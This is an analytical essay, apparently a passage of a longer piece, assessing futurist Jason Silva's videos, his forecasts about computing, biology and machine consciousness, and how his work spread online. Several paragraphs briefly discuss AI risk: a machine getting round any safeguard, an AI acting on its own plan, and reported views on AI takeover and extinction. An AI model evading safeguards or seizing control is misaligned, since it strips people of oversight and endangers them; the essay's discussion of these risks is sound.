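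Van Mensvoort (2012), in *We want you to be Radically Open*, was more impressed. He thought Silva used visual references the way scientists use citations, and hoped more researchers would turn to video. He was right that many scientific papers go unread. But an image that passes in a second or two mostly shows that Silva has done some reading, without giving viewers a source where they can check a claim, as a citation does.

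Later in 2012 Silva made a short about the human brain as a sexual ornament. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller had argued in *The Mating Mind* (2000) that art, humour and intelligence evolved partly because they attracted mates, much like a peacock's tail. The biologist Carin Bondar used the film in *Today's Evolutionary Success = Your Number of Twitter Followers* to ask whether people now care more about spreading memes than genes. Silva went further in his interview with Costello, saying that evolution once needed death but that the switch from genes to memes has made death "obsolete". Culture can change without anybody dying, though it may change more slowly if the same people stay in charge for centuries, and this kind of change does not help a body to last longer.

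In December 2012, 33rd Square's *Jason Silva Wants Your ATTENTION* (2012) introduced a film about cinema's power to capture and manage attention, which Silva considers necessary for persuading or changing anybody. Costello had already told Silva that he now struggled to read long novels and blamed easily digested things like Silva's videos. Silva accepted that short bursts of inspiration can be addictive and that viewers have to ration them, but his longer-term answer was that people will upgrade their brains.

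### From a $60 million computer to a phone

Silva's favourite evidence for such upgrades was the history of computing. In December 2011 he said that in 40 years a $60 million computer had become a phone a thousand times more powerful. He repeated the example to Costello without the price, after quoting a line about weeks in which decades happen. He credited the line to Kurzweil, though people usually attribute it to Lenin.

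The example implies a rate of improvement. Assume that the phone costs $600:

- Fall in price: $60,000,000 ÷ $600 = 100,000-fold
- Gain in power per dollar: 1,000 × 100,000 = 100 million-fold, or 10⁸
- Number of doublings: log₂(10⁸) ≈ 26.6
- Time per doubling: 40 years ÷ 26.6 ≈ 1.5 years

The result does not depend much on the prices. Sixty million dollars looks high for 1971, when Control Data's 7600, one of the fastest computers on sale, cost about $5 million. Using that price instead gives a doubling every 1.7 years.

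Twenty more years at Silva's rate would bring another 10,000-fold gain. Hardware has probably improved more slowly. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu (2022) found in *Trends in GPU price-performance* that the graphics chips typically used for machine learning doubled their performance per dollar about every 2.07 years, which would be a gain of about 800-fold over 20 years.

Silva also expected computers to shrink from the size of a phone to the size of a blood cell while becoming more powerful. Today's best chips pack roughly 200 million transistors into a square millimetre. At that density, a flat chip as wide as a red blood cell would hold about 10,000 transistors, similar to the number in early home computer processors. Engineers could stack several layers, but they are still very far from fitting a phone's computing power into a cell.

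AI has become cheaper much faster than Silva's example suggests. In "AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology" (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a 100 million-fold fall would take just over seven years instead of 40. But Silva compares how much computing a dollar buys, while Epoch AI measures the cost of answers of a fixed quality, which also falls when developers find better algorithms or train small models to do what once required large ones. A 13-fold fall in that cost doesn't mean that chips are 13 times better or that the most capable models are getting cheaper to build.

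### Is biology becoming an information technology?

Silva told Costello that biology was becoming an information technology. As evidence, he cited genome sequencing, which was improving faster than Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The physicist Freeman Dyson had written about people composing genomes as they compose verse, and Silva expected artists to move into the biology lab.

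Silva was right about sequencing. According to the US National Human Genome Research Institute, the cost of sequencing one human genome fell from about $95 million in September 2001 to $7,700 in January 2012. But the decline slowed just as he was celebrating it. The cost fell to about $525 by May 2022, a slower improvement than Moore's law.

By contrast, Scannell and colleagues (2012), in *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency*, found that the number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950. They called this Eroom's law, from "Moore" spelled backwards. Drugs had become more expensive to develop even though chemists had become far faster at making and screening molecules.

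| Measure | Period | Change | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power per dollar, from Silva's example | 1971 to 2011 | 100 million-fold rise | Doubles every 1.5 years |
| Cost of sequencing a human genome | 2001 to 2012 | 12,000-fold fall | Halves every 9 months |
| Cost of sequencing a human genome | 2012 to 2022 | 15-fold fall | Halves every 2.7 years |
| New drugs per billion dollars of research | 1950 to 2010 | 80-fold fall | Halves every 9 years |

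Scannell and colleagues suggest several reasons. A new drug has to improve on every earlier one, including cheap drugs that already work well. Regulators have become more cautious after each disaster. Companies may also have relied too much on screening huge numbers of molecules against a single target, which poorly predicts how a drug will work in a whole patient.

Drug development has improved somewhat since then. *Breaking Eroom's Law* (Ringel et al., 2020) found that the decline stopped around 2010, partly because of better knowledge of the causes of disease. *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel et al., 2024) found that drugs supported by human genetic evidence are 2.6 times as likely to succeed in trials. That is good evidence that reading genomes helps, but drugs are still expensive to develop. *Measuring the return from pharmaceutical innovation* (Deloitte,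 2025) put the average cost at 20 large companies at $2.23 billion per drug in 2024, slightly more than the year before.

Silva's slogan is true of reading DNA, and increasingly of designing molecules, but much less true of finding out whether a treatment works, because doctors still have to give it to people and wait to see the results. The wait would be especially long for an ageing treatment if the aim is to show that people live longer.

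### Conscious machines and the case for worrying

When Know Your Meme interviewed him in March 2012, Silva was excited about Cleverbot, a chatbot that a festival audience in India had rated 59 per cent human the previous September, compared with 63 per cent for the real people. Silva predicted that people will simply accept machines as conscious because they already do this with each other. Nobody can be sure anyone else is conscious, he said, but people assume it because others respond to the subtleties of conversation.

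Cleverbot is a bad example for this argument because it reused things that people had typed to it. Its replies seemed human because humans had written them. People also have evidence beyond conversation that other people are conscious, since they have similar brains and know from their own case that such a brain can be conscious.

Silva credited the argument to Kurzweil, who had debated the question with the computer scientist David Gelernter at MIT in 2006. KurzweilAI's *Gelernter, Kurzweil debate machine consciousness* (2006) describes the choice as between conscious machines and "super-intelligent robotic 'zombies'". Gelernter thought it very unlikely that anyone could build a conscious mind out of software. Kurzweil expects people to accept that machines are conscious, but he also says no scientific test can prove it, a qualification Silva left out.

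Silva's claim has held up quite well as a forecast of public opinion. Colombatto and Fleming (2024) found that 67 per cent of 300 Americans thought ChatGPT might have some degree of consciousness (*Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*). But Silva also said people would stop asking the question, and they have not.

Silva had less to say about danger. In September 2012 he told Costello that people should be "excited — and not fearful" about what artists and scientists will create in biology labs. He compared today's worries with the moral panic over the telegraph and with Socrates' belief that writing would weaken people's memories. Socrates may have been right, since few people now memorise long poems, but writing was worth the loss. But the comparison leaves out an important difference. Unlike a book, an engineered virus could infect people, and an AI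 system might act on a plan of its own.

Kurzweil, Silva's favourite author, takes both dangers seriously. *The Singularity Is Near* has a long chapter on "promise and peril", written partly in response to the computer scientist Bill Joy, who had proposed in 2000 that humanity give up some technologies. Kurzweil rejects a general ban because he thinks it would require a totalitarian government, deny cures to sick people and drive the research underground. But he supports narrower limits, such as a rule against building nanomachines that can copy themselves in the wild, and wants much more spending on defences against engineered viruses. Silva was inviting people to compose genomes like poetry, but Kurzweil thought some genomes too dangerous to print, and in 2005 he and Joy publicly criticised the decision to publish the genome of the 1918 influenza virus.

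Kurzweil is least reassuring about AI. He concedes that nothing can guarantee protection against a machine more intelligent than its makers, because it could find a way round any safeguard. He hopes that AI will develop gradually in an open market, where each step has to win acceptance and the technology may come to reflect human values. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, is less hopeful. Forbes Australia reported in "'Sock puppets'" (November 2026) that he sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Kurzweil remains an optimist, but his book does explain what could go wrong.

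## How the films spread online, and what Silva did next

Silva began by sending the *Turning Into Gods* teaser to people likely to share it. The Loveland blogger posted it on 2 May 2010. Danaylov put it on Singularity Weblog by 13 May and had Silva on his podcast on 4 October. Danaylov's favourite part of the conversation was a passage Silva shared from the Imaginary Foundation, the design label that later supplied images for *Radical Openness*. It recommends being "for rather than against" things and not letting problems dominate one's thinking. This cheerful advice is a poor guide for judging forecasts, because forecasts improve when people look for problems in them.

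General sites were slower to cover Silva's work. Gizmodo ran his synopsis, probably late in 2010. On 3 January 2011, Christianity Today published a notice made up mostly of phrases from that synopsis, including the promise to "play jazz with the universe". Riley posted the trailer on The Rumpus, a literary site, in June 2011.

Silva had planned a series of teasers as viral marketing, and Dangerous Minds posted two more videos along with the first. One was his conversation with Barry Ptolemy. In the other, he discussed the extended mind thesis of the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. They argue that a notebook can literally be part of a person's mind if the person relies on it the way other people rely on memory.

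The interest from these sites was less independent than a list of them suggests. The Gizmodo editor introduced Silva as "our friend", and Dangerous Minds called him a "pal" and announced in the same post that he would be writing for the site. Silva also already had some public profile. Before the teaser came out, Brain Pickings had listed his other work with Lugavere, which included presenting Pangea Day, a worldwide film event in 2008 that grew out of a TED prize, and appearing in an advertising campaign for Gap.

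### Why the videos were easy to share

Vimeo let bloggers put a video in a post by pasting in a line of code. Readers could watch for free without leaving the blog, and the blogger needed to write only a few sentences. On 12 December 2011, Rob Alderson recommended the short films in a single paragraph on the design site It's Nice That. He began by admiring Silva's job title, "filmmaker, futurist, epiphany addict".

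Silva also wrote essays for many of the outlets where he wanted viewers. By the time he joined Dangerous Minds, he had written for *Vanity Fair*, *Fast Company*, the *Huffington Post* and Big Think. An editor who took an essay could run a video with it, and the essay explained why such videos mattered. In *On the Creating and Sharing of Awe*, an article for Vice, Silva argued that people need "new ways of digesting these ideas" as technology changes them.

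The alternative to online distribution was the cinema. On 3 August 2011, Ptolemy's company and its partners broadcast a discussion with Kurzweil from the Lincoln Center in New York to nearly 500 cinemas. In a promotional interview on the *Transcendent Man* website, Silva called cinema the most powerful way to move people's hearts and minds. But unlike his shorts, which people could find months later, the event was shown for one night only and needed a famous hall and a panel that included Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

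Silva overstated the gap in the market when he described it to Costello, since similar videos already existed. In March 2012 he told Know Your Meme that the viral video that had inspired him most was the *Sagan Series*, in which a fan set the astronomer Carl Sagan's narration to music and film clips. Silva added a living presenter, who could also give interviews and appear on stage.

Some bloggers shared the films more for their style than for their argument. Summer Johnson McGee embedded one of the shorts on the blog of the *American Journal of Bioethics*. In *The Most Interesting Neuroethicist and Philosopher You've Never Met*, McGee agreed with Silva that academics know nothing about packaging, and thought colleagues would do better to pay as much attention to the medium as to the message. This gives some support to Silva's old complaint about art direction, because his packaging reached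 people who had no particular interest in the singularity, but it does not show that they came to believe in it. McGee does not discuss whether any of Silva's predictions are likely to come true.

Errors also appeared as the films spread. Costello's published interview credits a phrase about "cosmic revolutionaries" to Aaron Harrington instead of Alan. The blog Integral Options, which posted one of Silva's talks, defined the singularity as the moment when machines become conscious, whereas Kurzweil defines it by the speed of change. Viewers usually have to trust the speaker for names and definitions in a fast monologue, which are harder to check than those in a book.

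### The Singularity Summit and its organiser

By autumn 2011 Silva was also speaking at conferences. On 14 October *Reason* published an interview by Weissmueller and Matar, and the next day the two-day Singularity Summit opened at the 92nd Street Y in New York. Silva gave a talk there about science and imagination, titled "The Undivided Mind". The programme also included Kurzweil, the investor Peter Thiel and Ken Jennings, the quiz champion who had lost to IBM's Watson computer on *Jeopardy!* that February.

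Integral Options' *Jason Silva, Christof Koch, Jaan Tallinn* (2011) collects three talks from the summit, including Silva's. The blogger thought the speakers greatly overestimated the chance that the world they imagined would arrive within our children's lifetimes, but posted the talks because of an interest in what the research could do for people now. Free video therefore sometimes reached people outside Silva's natural audience.

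The organiser was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a Californian non-profit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had started the summits with Kurzweil and Thiel at Stanford in 2006. Despite its name, the institute was worried about the singularity. Yudkowsky argued that a machine far more intelligent than people would pursue whatever goals it ended up with, and that most possible goals would be incompatible with human survival. The institute therefore worked on "friendly AI", meaning AI designed from the start to have goals that are safe for people.

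MIRI has since become much more pessimistic. By 2024 it had concluded that further AI development would lead to human extinction by default, and in 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In 2011, Silva and his hosts agreed that machine intelligence would transform the world, but disagreed about how much could go wrong on the way. Silva usually reassures people that they will get used to new technologies they fear at first, while Yudkowsky worried that people might not survive long enough to adapt to machine intelligence.

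More invitations followed. Silva's HuffPost biography, apparently from the first half of 2012, says that he gave talks at the DLD conference in Munich and at TEDActive, and that The Economist's World in 2012 festival featured his work. He had also become a fellow of the Hybrid Reality Institute, which studied how humans and machines are growing together.

### The Atlantic and TEDGlobal

On 12 April 2012 *The Atlantic* published Ross Andersen's profile of Silva, "A Timothy Leary for the Viral Video Age". McGee repeated the description, and Silva was still using it in a biography four years later. A passage from the article, quoted by Afflictor, explains why Leary appealed to Silva. In this story, McLuhan visits Leary in prison and tells him to refine his "packaging" to compete in the marketplace of ideas. Leary learns to smile and leaves prison as a performance philosopher who is welcome on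 talk shows.

Leary remembered it differently. In his autobiography, *Flashbacks*, McLuhan gives him the advice over lunch at the Plaza Hotel in the 1960s. Leary was also famous long before he went to prison. His career suggests that the way an idea is packaged can make it popular but harder for careful researchers to work on. His publicity made him and LSD household names, but many scientists blamed it for the backlash that shut down most psychedelic research.

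TEDGlobal used *Radical Openness* as opening entertainment that June, according to Bondar. This was a prominent place for the film, but showing a film as entertainment is a weaker endorsement of its ideas than inviting someone to defend them. On 8 July, Andrew Sullivan's political blog The Dish shared the film in a post also titled *Radical Openness* (2012). The post is mostly a quotation in which Silva calls his videos "souvenirs that I'm bringing back with me from the ecstatic state". He compares them to cathedrals and paintings, which also preserve a passing vision. By this standard, a video succeeds if it makes viewers feel what Silva felt, whether or not the vision was accurate.

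### How many people watched

There are no dated view counts for *The Immortalists*, the *Turning Into Gods* teaser or the shorts of 2011 and 2012. Bondar wrote that the series was getting "massive traction" but gave no number. The HuffPost biography quotes TED's curator, Chris Anderson, calling one film "stunning". The praise comes from someone who knows the field, but Silva had every reason to pick the most flattering remark, and it does not show how many people watched.

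Silva's large audience numbers came with his later work. In 2013 he began hosting *Brain Games*, the National Geographic series for which he had paused his feature. That year he also made a series with Ptolemy, with whom he had hoped in 2010 to collaborate on *Turning Into Gods*. On 22 May 2013 he launched *Shots of Awe*, a YouTube channel of weekly monologues, as part of Discovery's online network TestTube.

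Know Your Meme reports that one episode, *Existential Bummer*, gained more than 2.9 million views within two years of its release that September. It is about how to cope emotionally with the fact that nothing lasts. In 2009 Silva had dismissed most ways of coping with death as inadequate and demanded a cure, but his most successful early episode returned to the problem without proposing a technological solution. By September 2015 he had more than 293,000 likes on Facebook and 112,000 followers on Twitter.

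The best-known figure is Silva's own claim, in a biography published in December 2016, that *Shots of Awe* had 100 million views (Silva, 2016). If episodes had come out weekly since the launch, there would have been about 190 by then, with an average of roughly 500,000 views each, which is believable for a channel with at least one hit of 2.9 million. But in October 2026 Silva's website still put the total at "100M+", so either the series has attracted far fewer viewers since 2016 or nobody has updated the number. He also says that *Brain Games* reached 171 countries, which shows how widely National Geographic distributed it but not how many people watched.

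### Silva on AI in 2026

Silva was still enthusiastic about technology after his years in television. An interviewer who met him at London's Science Museum for a New Statesman profile found an "evangelical belief" in technology as a force for good. Silva said that nature is "just nanotechnology that works" and, like Kurzweil, that people fail to foresee exponential change because of how their brains are wired.

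His latest dated appearance is Reason's *What if the future is actually good?* (2026), an interview with Nick Gillespie from 12 August. They discuss Silva's book *The Ecstatic States of America*, which combines AI with psychedelics, and why he is optimistic when so many people are anxious. Gillespie presents the book as an update of the techno-optimism (the belief that technology has improved life and will keep doing so) that once filled the *Whole Earth Catalog* and early issues of *Wired*. They spend about seven minutes on AI and about fourteen on drugs. Silva had linked drugs and technology before, in a 2011 *Reason* interview about how drugs had helped to invent the internet and the singularity.

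But he has added a qualification. The description of his 2019 talk *We Are the Gods Now!* counts AI among humanity's new godlike powers and warns that how people use them "will determine our fate". On his website he now tells potential clients that "exponential power requires exponential wisdom". He said very little like this between 2009 and 2012. The site does not explain what wisdom would require in practice, such as which systems developers should delay or who should decide, so anyone from Yudkowsky to the head of an AI company could agree with the slogan.

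A bigger change is that Silva now disclaims prediction. In 2012 he described the singularity as a metaphor based on real data and expected engineers to defeat ageing. He now introduces his talks with the words "This is not prediction" and offers people living through change a "cognitive reframe" that replaces fear with curiosity. None of the four talks he advertises is about defeating ageing. The change makes his position much easier to defend, because the passage of time cannot prove an attitude wrong. It also means that he treats anxiety about AI mainly as a mood to improve, much as he once treated the acceptance of death as a symptom of fear. Whether curiosity is a better response than fear depends on how dangerous the technology is, which a change of attitude cannot determine.

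Silva recommends treating AI as "a cognitive partner, not a replacement self", which fits his old interest in the extended mind. Clark and Chalmers's main example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's who looks up an address in his notebook instead of remembering it. They count the notebook as part of Otto's mind partly because he trusts it automatically and wrote in it only what he had already accepted. An AI system produces answers that its user has never checked, so it is more like a well-read adviser than a memory. Silva is therefore right to warn people against handing over their judgement.

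Silva also says that as AI makes answers abundant, "the advantage moves to imagination", meaning the human ability to ask better questions and connect distant ideas. This may be good advice for a company today, but it is hard to reconcile with Kurzweil's forecast that machines will eventually exceed every human ability, including imagination. Kurzweil expects people to keep up by merging with the machines, as Silva also expected in 2012. If that forecast is right, the advantage Silva now promises his audiences is temporary unless they merge with machines.
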